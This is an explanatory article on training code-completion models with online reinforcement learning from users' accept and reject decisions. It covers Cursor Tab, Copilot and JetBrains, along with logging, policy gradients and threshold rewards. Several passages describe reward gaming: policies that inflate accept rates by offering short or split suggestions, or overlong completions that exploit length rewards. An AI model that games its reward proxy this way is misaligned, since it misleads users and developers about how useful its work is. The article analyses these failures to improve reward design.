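# Online reinforcement learning from users' accept and reject decisions

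## How a model learns from what its users accept

Online reinforcement learning from user decisions trains an AI model while people are using it. After a user accepts or rejects one of the model's proposals, training makes similar proposals more or less likely. In reinforcement learning, each output gets a numerical score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model to raise the average score. The method is "online" because new versions go out to users within hours, and users' reactions to each version are used to train the next one.

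The best-documented cases are code editors. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Suppose a developer has a list called `prices` and types `total = `. The editor proposes `sum(prices)`, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key or reject by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these outcomes. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which came to more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of outcomes to train on.

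### Once around the loop

A cycle starts with a context, which is all the input the model receives when it produces a suggestion: the open file, the cursor position and recent edits. From the context, the model computes a probability for each option, including making no suggestion, and the system draws one. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each option a probability in a given context. The draw has to be partly random, because if the policy always made the same suggestion in the same context, there would be no evidence about the alternatives.

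The editor then displays the suggestion and the developer responds. This step needs very little code. The developers of RLinf, an open-source training framework, rebuilt Cursor's loop around an editor plugin called Continue. As RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) explains, the modified plugin reports `accepted=True` when the user presses Tab, and `accepted=False` when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. (RLinf had too few real users to train on, so a language model graded the completions instead. Its test scores therefore show that the software works, and nothing about learning from people.)

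The editor sends the user's response to a server, which stores it with the suggestion as a log record. A reward function turns the record into a number. In simplified form, Tab's reward is positive for an accept, negative for a reject and zero for silence. Training code uses a large batch of records to calculate how to change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Engineers deploy the result as a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), whose suggestions produce the next batch of records. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Fast turnaround matters because the basic update is mathematically correct only for suggestions drawn from the policy it is updating.

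Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that its accept rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor has since applied the loop to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and making edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a cycle takes about five hours. Before a new checkpoint goes live, the engineers run it through a fixed set of tests to check that it has not become worse in ways the user signals missed. The Tab account does not mention this step.

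### What the log has to hold

Neither of Cursor's posts specifies a log format, but we can infer the fields a record needs from what the training code has to compute and what someone may later want to check.

| Field | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The file, the cursor after `total = `, the latest edits | Nobody can recompute the suggestion's probability or its gradient |
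| Suggestion | `sum(prices)`, exactly as generated | There is nothing to make more or less likely |
| Propensity | 0.6 | Nobody can correct for how often the old policy chose this suggestion |
| Checkpoint | The identifier of the deployed version | Records from different policies mix unnoticed |
| Shown | Yes | A suggestion that never reached the screen looks like a rejected one |
| Outcome | Accepted with Tab | There is no reward |
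| Time | Displayed at 14:02:07, accepted at 14:02:09 | Nobody can order the records or connect them with later events, such as the user deleting the text |

The propensity is the probability with which the policy that produced the record chose the recorded suggestion. It is safer to log this number when the suggestion is drawn than to recompute it later from the context and the checkpoint, because the recomputed number will be slightly off. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that the software serving a model and the software training it can assign different probabilities to the same text even when the weights are identical, because they differ in numerical precision and in how they split up the computation.

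Recording whether an edit was shown also takes more than a yes-or-no field. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has a newer model that can return several edits in one response. The editor displays the first edit and caches the others so that they can appear as soon as the developer accepts (Gong, Liggett, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). Some of the cached edits are never displayed. Others appear after the file has changed, so the developer judges them in a different context from the one in which the model wrote them.

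The same work gives a reason to add an eighth field, the editor's version and settings. Microsoft's engineers cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% without changing the checkpoint, just by preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing. Someone reading a log that omitted this change would think the model was better than it was.

### One decision, one reward

The simplest way to treat such a log is as a set of separate decisions. A context arrives, the policy picks one suggestion, and a reward for that suggestion comes back. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" in a casino. The gambler pulls one lever and sees what it pays, but never learns what the other levers would have paid. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees relevant information before choosing. The formal assumption is that each choice affects the immediate reward but not which contexts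 come later.

This also fits systems other than editors. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the decision whether to fetch documents for a language model in the same way, because feedback arrives immediately after each decision and concerns only that decision.

The bandit view assumes that a suggestion doesn't affect later contexts. For code this is convenient and often close enough, but it is strictly false because accepted text becomes part of the file, which is the next context. Suppose that suggestion A renames a parameter and developers accept it 30% of the time. If they do, the editor then offers to rename the parameter where the function is called, and they accept that 90% of the time. Suggestion B finishes the current line, and developers accept it 40% of the time, but it leads to no further suggestions. With one point per accept, the bandit view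 scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.4, so training moves towards B. Counting the follow-up raises A's score to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57, so training should have moved towards A. Cursor evidently ran into this problem, since Jain mentions that the reward it uses allows for the chance of jumping elsewhere in the code and showing more suggestions.

The problem is worse for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls (requests to run a command or read a file) before anyone judges the result. In its account of training Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a single mistaken call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. One reward for the whole session therefore gives very little information about which step to change.

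### The policy gradient

Training needs to know which small change to the weights would raise the average reward. That direction is the gradient, written ∇. Write *x* for the context, *a* for a suggestion, π(*a* | *x*) for the probability the policy gives it, and *r*(*x*, *a*) for the average reward when users see *a* in *x*. The average reward *J* is then the sum over all suggestions of π(*a* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *a*), averaged over contexts. Its gradient takes three lines:

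(1) ∇*J* = average over *x* of Σₐ *r*(*x*, *a*) · ∇π(*a* | *x*)

(2) ∇*J* = average over *x* of Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *a*) · ∇log π(*a* | *x*)

(3) ∇*J* = average over *x*, and over *a* drawn from π, of *r*(*x*, *a*) · ∇log π(*a* | *x*)

Line 1 holds because the weights affect only π, not the mix of contexts or how a developer reacts to a given suggestion in a given context. This relies on the bandit assumption that suggestions don't alter later contexts. If they do, line 1 is missing a term, and the usual fix is to credit each suggestion with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. Line 2 uses the chain rule, by which ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. Line 3 restates line 2, since a sum weighted by the policy's probabilities is an average over suggestions drawn from the policy.

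The method depends on the step from line 1 to line 3. Computing line 1 requires the reward of every possible suggestion, including those nobody saw. Line 3 requires only the suggestions that the policy drew and their outcomes, which a log can supply. Ronald Williams published this way of estimating the gradient in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and Lambert derives the more general version for whole sequences of actions.

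Suppose the policy offers the developer who typed `total = ` one of two suggestions, `sum(prices)` with probability 0.6 or `len(prices)` with probability 0.4. Developers accept `sum(prices)` 50% of the time and `len(prices)` 20% of the time. An accept earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

A single weight θ controls the choice. The probability of `sum(prices)` is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.6 at θ = 0.405. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for `sum(prices)` and −0.6 for `len(prices)`. Out of 1,000 displays, 600 show `sum(prices)`, and users accept 300 of them, each of which adds 0.4 to the total gradient. The other 400 show `len(prices)`, and users accept 80 of them, each of which subtracts 0.6. The total is 120 − 48 = 72, or 0.072 per display. Differentiating the average reward directly gives the same answer: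 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.072. Adding 0.072 to θ raises the probability of `sum(prices)` to about 0.617 and the average reward to about 0.385.

Each accept of `len(prices)` moved the policy towards the worse suggestion. Single records often mislead in this way, and only their average points in the right direction. Even in this toy case, with only one weight and two suggestions, one record's push has a standard deviation of about 0.27, nearly four times the true gradient of 0.072. It takes around 1,400 records to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gradient. This is consistent with Jackson and colleagues' finding that their objective is noisy and needs large batches.

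A real suggestion consists of many tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The suggestion's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same formula applies, and every token receives the same reward.

### Annotators, tests and users

The same gradient drives most reinforcement learning on language models. The source of the reward is what varies.

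In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that became widely known with ChatGPT, paid annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model can score any text, including text no person has read, but its scores are guesses. This is one reason the standard recipe Lambert describes penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the original model. An accept in an editor is direct feedback from someone who has to work with the code, but it covers only the suggestion that user saw.

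In automatically checked tasks, a program replaces the human by running tests on the model's code. This works badly for short completions, which are often fragments that cannot run by themselves. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, concludes that running them is usually too resource-intensive or too rarely informative to serve as the main reward. Automatic checking suits agents much better, and simulated coding environments remain the main way to train models like Composer. According to Jackson and colleagues, the weakness of these environments is that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Tests can establish that an edit works, while an accept gives evidence about whether the developer wanted it at that moment.

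Checked tasks have an advantage over live users because the model can attempt each task repeatedly. For the first stage of Copilot's new model, Gong and colleagues drew eight attempts at each task, graded them all, and scored each against a baseline computed from the group. They also dropped tasks that the model passed nearly always or too rarely, because it learns little from them. A developer at work sees one suggestion and responds once, so RLinf could not use GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same input.

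Microsoft had plenty of accepts and rejects, but it based this model's reward on rule-based checks and a language model acting as judge. It used the recorded decisions to tune the judge's instructions. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the judge's verdicts with what users had done and rewrote the instructions, which reduced wrongly failed examples by 8.4% and wrongly passed ones by 1.1%. Those gains were measured on the same examples used for the tuning, so they probably overstate the judge's improvement somewhat. Live users are involved only at the end, when randomized experiments compare the finished candidates. Cursor's and Microsoft's published results start from different baselines and do not show which approach works better.

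In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Tencent's engineers drop the reward altogether and train a completion model to reproduce the code that was at the cursor position once the developer had moved on. Another model first trims that code to a suitable length. The engineers argue that the developer's final code contains the correction, whereas a reward only grades the attempt. The acceptance rate in production rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

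### From clicks to code

Web advertising used this loop long before code editors did. An ad server picks an advertisement by predicting whether the visitor will click, logs the result, and retrains on the log. News and video recommenders do the same with articles and films. Early code assistants adopted the click predictor almost unchanged. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot scored its suggestions with a small statistical model and hid any that scored below 15%. The model had 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Jain, who recounts the finding, guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. The filter did not change the model that wrote the code. In 2025 Cursor's Tab began using users' decisions to update the weights of the model that writes the suggestions, and Composer followed in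 March 2026. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees and a $300 million valuation, now sells a service that lets customers connect an open model to their own product and retrain it automatically on the feedback they collect, and that its first clients include legal and financial software companies.

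## What an accept or a reject records

The worked examples so far treated an accept as a yes and everything else as a no. In practice, developers sometimes press Tab to accept a suggestion just to read the code properly, and suggestions often disappear before anyone has looked at them. What the model learns depends on how these cases are classified in the log.

### From opportunity to persistence

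*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022), defines four events for suggestions from an early version of Copilot. An opportunity occurs when a suggestion might be appropriate under the editor's rules, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. A suggestion counts as shown when it appears on the screen, as accepted when the developer adds it to the file, and as persisting if it is still there after a set time. Over four weeks, the average user had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, for a shown rate of 14% and an accept rate of 27%.

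A generated completion may never reach the screen, because the model takes time to generate it and the developer may keep typing in the meantime. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes code editors, 31% of generated completions reach the screen and users accept 31% of those. Users therefore accept about one in ten generated completions.

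Ziegler and colleagues measured persistence at four points after the accept, and in two ways. "Unchanged" means that the text is identical. "Mostly unchanged" means that it differs by less than a third in Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing the average user's counts gives these shares of accepted suggestions:

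| Time after the accept | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% | 86% |
| 120 seconds | 57% | 81% |
| 300 seconds | 52% | 78% |
| 600 seconds | 48% | 76% |

The looser measure allows small corrections, but it counts changed characters regardless of meaning. Suppose the developer accepts `sum(prices)` and then changes it to `max(prices)`. Three of eleven characters are different, or 27%, so the suggestion counts as "mostly unchanged" even though the program now computes something else. If the developer had changed it to `sum(p.price for p in items)`, the suggestion would have failed the test, even though the code would still sum the prices.

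It isn't obvious how long to wait, either. Ziegler and colleagues expect that after a while a suggestion becomes part of the code, so later changes have little to do with Copilot. A long wait also delays the reward.

Researchers study whether code written by agents persists over months, and the result can depend on how they track lines and when they measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares lines written by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, with lines written by people. If the analysis follows each line as it moves around the file, developers modify Devin's lines at a rate 29% higher than human lines. The difference disappears if the analysis goes by line numbers, which can mistake a line that has moved for one that has changed. Thirty days after the code was merged, 88.2% of Devin's lines and 90.4% of human lines were untouched, but the order reverses after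 45 to 60 days, and for most of the following months a larger share of Devin's lines remains untouched.

### What counts as a rejection

An accept requires a keypress, and many logs record a reject whenever that keypress is missing. RLinf records one if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes any other edit. A developer who reads `sum(prices)`, decides that it is wrong and types something else therefore produces the same record as three developers who hadn't judged the suggestion: one who was looking at documentation and never noticed it, one who was typing quickly and entered the next character before taking it in, and one who was still thinking when the ten seconds ran out.

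The other cases seem to be common. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 21 programmers worked with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They accepted 80% of suggestions when they were checking them, 7% when they were writing new code, and none when they were looking up documentation.

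These figures put a rough upper limit on how many rejections were considered refusals. Participants accepted 34% of all suggestions and 80% of those they were checking, so they can have been checking at most 0.34 / 0.8 = 43% of suggestions. They rejected a fifth of those, or 9% of all suggestions, compared with 66% rejected overall. So at most about one rejection in eight came from someone who was mainly occupied with checking the suggestion. (Elsewhere the paper gives the acceptance probability during checking as 70%, which would raise the limit to a little over one in five.) Each interval could have only one label, so a quick glance in the middle of typing would not be recorded. Still, it would usually be wrong to treat a logged rejection as a considered refusal.

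The ten-second limit fits some users better than others. Programmers in the same study who checked a suggestion before accepting it took about four seconds on average. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) observed 55 first-year programming students, who took an average of 12.2 seconds to do anything after a suggestion appeared. A ten-second cutoff would have recorded many suggestions as rejected before these students had reacted.

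Some editors now distinguish between the ways a suggestion can go away. Microsoft's programming interface for completion plugins in its VS Code editor reports whether the user explicitly accepted the suggestion, explicitly rejected it, or ignored it. For ignored suggestions, it also reports whether a newer suggestion replaced it and whether the user typed something that didn't match it. Microsoft has deprecated an older function that only reported a rejection. JetBrains computes a separate cancel rate from Escape presses, mouse clicks and cursor movements, because de Moor and colleagues think these are more likely than continued typing to reflect frustration. None of these signals shows whether the user looked at the suggestion.

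### Hard cases

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before judging it. They may want to see it in normal code colouring instead of the grey Copilot uses for suggestions, or Copilot may be offering a function line by line, so that the first lines make no sense without the later ones. Mozannar and colleagues found 61 intervals in which participants had put off thinking about a suggestion in this way. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The researchers concluded that plain accept rates are inflated and recommended counting the suggestions that are still in the code after a set period, such as ten minutes.

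Many accepted completions don't last long. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. They mostly left a completion nearly intact or removed it altogether. The dataset contains only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so the share abandoned among all accepts may differ. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) found much lower survival in logs from short laboratory programming tasks. Of the accepted completions with at least 40 characters, 13.7% were intact at the end of the task, and participants had discarded 62.2%.

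In a separate set of writing sessions, people kept 93% of the characters that the AI inserted. Some faulty prose may have survived because writers can't run it to find errors, as programmers can with code. But the writers may also have chosen well, since they paused for nearly three seconds after accepting a suggestion. A high retention rate is therefore harder to interpret in a writing assistant than in a code editor.

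In the opposite case, the user rejects a suggestion and then imitates it. Of Hutchison and colleagues' 55 students, 34 typed out at least one suggestion by hand instead of pressing Tab. RLinf's rule, as described, would count this as a rejection because the student made another edit. The 2022 version of Copilot avoided this mistake by registering a rejection only if the typing differed from the suggestion. Both rules would still record a rejection when a developer takes the idea but writes it differently.

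Users may also want only part of a suggestion. For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Shraddha Barke and two colleagues watched 20 programmers use Copilot. One accepted a 15-line suggestion and quickly deleted the contents of its branches, keeping only the control structure. Another had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java, found the declaration in a longer suggestion and copied that one line. VS Code lets users accept a suggestion one word or one line at a time and sends the plugin the number of characters accepted. The company logs studied in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also record the accepted share of each suggestion's length, along with the yes-or-no result. These records show when a user accepts the first line and stops, but capturing deletions after a full accept, as with the 15-line suggestion, also requires a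 persistence measure.

These choices change the acceptance rate a lot. Hutchison and colleagues count typing a suggestion out as an accept, and pressing Tab but immediately editing or deleting the text as a rejection. By their definition, the average student accepted 18.4 of about 73 suggestions, or 25%. If every press of Tab counts as an accept and nothing else does, the average is 35.4 accepts, or 48%.

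### Whether acceptance means usefulness

An accept is evidence that the user wanted the text at that moment, but it doesn't establish that the text helped. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) counts a suggestion as helpful if the time spent waiting for it, reading it and editing it is less than the time the user would have needed to write the code alone. Suppose that writing a function takes 60 seconds and reading the suggestion takes 10. If the user accepts and spends 20 seconds on corrections, the suggestion saves 30 seconds. If the corrections take 70 seconds, the user loses 20 seconds, but the log still contains an accept. The researchers would have liked to estimate these times directly, but their best prediction of reading time explained only 13% of the variation. They used the probability of acceptance instead, because they could estimate it reliably.

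The best-known evidence that acceptance tracks usefulness is Ziegler and colleagues' study. In early 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents' average agreement with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot, served as a score for perceived productivity. Accept rate correlated with this score at 0.24, the highest of any measure. Persistence rates, the shares of accepted suggestions that survived, had correlations between 0 and 0.07. The researchers had expected persistence to do better. Their explanation was that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the developer rewrites it.

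Part of the gap arises because the two rates have different denominators. A user who accepts one suggestion in a hundred and keeps it has a persistence rate of 100%, but has had little help. When the researchers divided by suggestions shown instead of suggestions accepted, the share still mostly unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of 0.22 with how productive people felt, almost as high as accept rate's. The study suggests that persistence adds little to accept rate as a predictor of perceived productivity, but it gives little reason to think that persistence is uninformative.

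Even the strongest correlation is weak, since accept rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score (0.24 squared). Using this result to justify a reward is also a problem, because the study compared users with one another and found that those who accept more feel somewhat more productive. It did not test what matters for training, which is whether the suggestions a given user accepts help more than the ones the same user rejects.

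It was influential nonetheless. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review, names it as one reason researchers so widely use accept rate to measure productivity. Newer evidence on the link is mixed. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), respondents who reported accepting more lines at once tended to feel more productive. This is consistent with the link, but both measures are self-reported, and the number of lines accepted at once is different from the accept rate.

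Studies that look at what people did are less encouraging. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, yet accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. That difference in accept rates could be chance. Among Hutchison and colleagues' students, the share of suggestions accepted with Tab had almost no relation to how many tests their programs passed (a correlation of −0.10). It was strongly correlated (0.73) with how often they accepted wrong suggestions the researchers had planted, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too. But a high accept rate can come from an uncritical user as easily as from a good model.

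The most relevant recent result comes from JetBrains, which ran randomized tests on live users. One test added a filter that hides suggestions users will probably reject. Accept rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of users' code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. Each group had at most 151 users, and the fall was not statistically significant. Another test, on about 3,500 users, added a model that decides when to request a completion. The accept rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant. Users may well have liked having fewer interruptions, but the accept rate alone would not have shown that the tool was writing less of their code.

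### The bias towards short suggestions

Accept rate also favours short suggestions. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has an 80% chance of being what the developer wants, independently of the others. The first line is right 80% of the time, but all five are right only 33% of the time. A model rewarded for each accept therefore gets more reward by offering only the first line.

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on real decisions learns this preference. They trained it on Copilot logs from 535 programmers to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion. Then they took 164 Python problems with known correct solutions and cut each solution off after every token, so `return` and `return np.mean(x)` would both be candidates. Every candidate was the beginning of a correct solution, and the model would ideally score the complete one highest.

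When the model was given only the problem description, the candidate it scored highest could be of any length, with no preference for complete solutions. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, which is closer to ordinary editing, it showed a bias toward short candidates. For more than 60 of the 164 problems, the highest-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token.

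The experiment has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Their model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot displayed, and Copilot may have shown short ones more often. The model's input was a fixed numerical summary of the text, which could distort the scores of fragments. No programmer saw the fragments, so the result shows only how a learned predictor of acceptance scores them. People might well reject a lone `return`. The predictor's errors still matter for training, because a policy trained on its scores would learn to produce whatever the predictor scores too highly.

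Ziegler and colleagues had warned of a related trick that works on real users and doesn't depend on errors in a predictor. Suppose Copilot shows 100 two-line suggestions and developers accept 30. It then switches to offering one line at a time, showing the second line only if the developer accepts the first. Developers see 100 first lines and accept 30, then see 30 second lines and accept them all. The accept rate rises from 30% to 60 / 130 = 46%, but the files contain exactly the same code.

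GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible accept rate. In October 2025, its engineers explained in *The road to better completions* that they had realized this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also optimize for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that users accept and keep, along with several other measures. They don't specify how long users have to keep the text. With the new model, accepted-and-retained characters rose by 20% and the accept rate by 12%. The model was also faster, so the change of target can't explain all of the gains.

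Counting characters removes the gain from splitting a suggestion, since two accepted halves contain as many characters as the whole. It also makes long suggestions more valuable. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments, so the engineers added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

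## Turning the decision into a reward

The examples so far gave a reward of 1 for an accept and 0 for everything else. With those rewards, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward than showing nothing, so training would produce an editor that always shows a suggestion. Showing nothing can be the better choice only if a rejected suggestion gets a lower reward than no suggestion.

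### A reward that sets a threshold

Jain explains Tab's reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accept then earns 0.75, a reject −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, showing the suggestion earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average, which is better than silence. If the chance is 10%, it earns 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, which is worse.

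The same construction works for any threshold τ between 0 and 1. An accept earns 1 − τ, a reject −τ and silence 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than τ.

This extends to a whole policy one context at a time. In each context, the policy divides its probability between silence, worth 0, and the possible suggestions, each worth its own *p* − τ. Its expected reward is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, which is highest when all the probability is on the largest value. The best policy therefore picks the suggestion with the highest chance of acceptance, shows it if that chance is above τ, and otherwise stays silent. The proof assumes that the policy can choose separately in every context and that a suggestion affects only its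 own reward. A real model uses the same parameters in all contexts, so training only gets close to this rule.

Only the proportions matter for the threshold. Rewards of 3, −1 and 0 also put it at 25%, though they make each update larger.

τ sets a minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, although Jain describes the policy as targeting a particular accept rate. Suppose there are four equally common situations, in which the best suggestion has a 10%, 30%, 50% or 90% chance of acceptance. With τ at 25%, the policy shows the last three and has an accept rate of 57%. It shows the 30% suggestion because doing so adds 0.05 to the reward on average. A policy trained to maximize the accept rate would show only the 90% suggestions. In *Windsurf Tab v2*, an account of the completion model in the Windsurf editor, Cognition warns that a company can raise its accept rate by requiring more confidence,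 until the model appears once an hour to suggest something obvious.

### Where the threshold should come from

Jain uses 25% as an example and doesn't derive it. Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from their definition of a helpful suggestion as one that saves the user time. A user who rejects a suggestion has already spent time checking it and still has to write the code by hand. Showing the suggestion and withholding it therefore cost the user the same time on average when the chance of acceptance is

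*p*\* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a reject − editing time after an accept)

Below this break-even chance, the suggestion costs more time than it saves.

Suppose checking takes 2 seconds, waiting 0, writing 12 and editing 4. The break-even chance is 2 / (12 − 4) = 25%. At that chance, the expected time with the suggestion is 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 12 seconds, the same as without it. At 50%, the suggestion saves 2 seconds on average, and at 10% it wastes 1.2 seconds.

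With these numbers, an accept saves 12 − 2 − 4 = 6 seconds and a reject wastes 2. Dividing both by 8, the difference between writing and editing time, gives Cursor's rewards of 0.75 and −0.25. The threshold reward can therefore be read as time saved, as long as that difference is about the same for all suggestions.

The break-even chance is sensitive to small changes in timing. One second of waiting raises it from 25% to 37.5%. If checking takes four seconds, as it did on average for programmers who checked before accepting in the earlier Copilot study, the chance rises to 50%.

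Mozannar and colleagues spell out three assumptions:

- The user can only accept or reject. This was nearly true in their logs, where users browsed through alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions.
- Editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a reject. If it doesn't, no chance of acceptance is high enough to justify showing the suggestion.
- A rejected suggestion makes no difference to how long the user then takes to write the code.

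The last assumption is the most doubtful, since people borrow ideas from suggestions they reject. If seeing the rejected suggestion cuts the writing time from 12 seconds to 11, the break-even chance falls to 14%. If the interruption raises the writing time to 13 seconds, the break-even chance rises to 33%.

The times are hard to estimate. A log records only the interval between a suggestion's appearance and the user's next action, which Hutchison and colleagues call dwell time, and the user may not have spent it checking the suggestion. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because pilot studies showed that users had not considered such suggestions. Once the editor has shown a suggestion, nobody can observe how long the same user would have taken to write the code without it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore use a constant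 that is no higher than the break-even chance of acceptance in any situation. Hiding only suggestions whose chance of acceptance is below this constant never hides one that would have saved time, but it still shows many that waste time.

An experiment can avoid part of the problem. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024), nine people typed 42 set sentences with and without suggestions. The researchers compared how long the same keystroke took in the same place under both conditions, in 3,968 cases. A suggestion delayed the next keystroke by 21 milliseconds on average, with a mean delay of 9 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and 50 if it didn't. When the researchers put these delays into their simulation, the best threshold was zero, meaning that the system should always show its top candidate.

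That result applies to people copying sentences, who know exactly which word comes next. Checking code takes far longer. The researchers also point out that people dislike suggestions that are always on, even when these barely slow them down, so the choice of τ depends on more than time saved.

Users also disagree about how much interruption they want. Cognition found that some customers called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough", so Windsurf now lets users choose a level of aggression. GitHub received similarly contradictory feedback on Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor, and is exploring a version that adapts to each developer. These preferences correspond to different values of τ in the reward. Training builds the threshold τ into the policy's weights, so a company that wants to offer several thresholds would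 have to train several policies or give the policy the desired level as an input.

### Adding length, persistence and jumps

The simple reward gives one accepted word the same credit as an accepted function. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code, but the company hasn't published the formula.

Chitnis and colleagues have published one for text. They measure everything in units of the time it takes to write one character:

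reward = length × (accepted − α) − β

Here "accepted" is 1 or 0, α is the penalty for each character the user has to read, and β is the fixed penalty for making the user look at the suggestion. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0. The policy should show a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is above α + β / length. With the researchers' initial estimates, α = 0.077 and β = 0.115, the threshold is 19% for a one-character suggestion and 8% for a twenty-character one, because the fixed penalty is spread over more text.

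Length also affects which suggestion has the highest expected reward. In the earlier example, each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 80% chance of being right. The policy can offer just the first line or continue for up to five. The table shows the expected reward with τ at 25%, assuming that users reject any suggestion containing a wrong line.

| Lines offered | Chance of acceptance | Simple reward | Accept and reject both multiplied by lines | Only accept multiplied by lines |
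|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | **0.55** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.26 | **0.79** | 1.03 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.16 | 0.64 | **1.08** |
| 5 | 33% | 0.08 | 0.39 | 1.06 |

The simple reward favours one line. Multiplying the rewards for both outcomes by length favours three lines and leaves the threshold at 25%. Multiplying only the reward for an accept favours four lines and lowers the threshold for a five-line suggestion to about 6%, so the policy would make long suggestions that users nearly always reject.

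Companies have had problems with completions that were too short and too long. Snowflake (2026), a data company that trained a completion model for the database language SQL, found that some of its early high-precision models often suggested a single correct word, which users said didn't help them much. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a model that was meant to complete one line but often continued for several. The reward for a correct first line also reinforced the extra lines, so the researchers added a strict length reward.

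The reward can account for persistence by counting an accept only if the user keeps the text. If users keep a share *q* of the suggestions they accept and the rest count as rejects, the expected reward is *pq* − τ, which is positive only when the chance of acceptance *p* is above τ / *q*. For Copilot, 76% of accepted suggestions were mostly unchanged after ten minutes, and using that share as *q* raises a threshold of 25% to 33%. The ranking of suggestions can also change. A suggestion that 40% of users accept, but only half of those keep, has an expected reward of 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. One that 30% accept, and 90% of those keep, has an expected reward of 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02.

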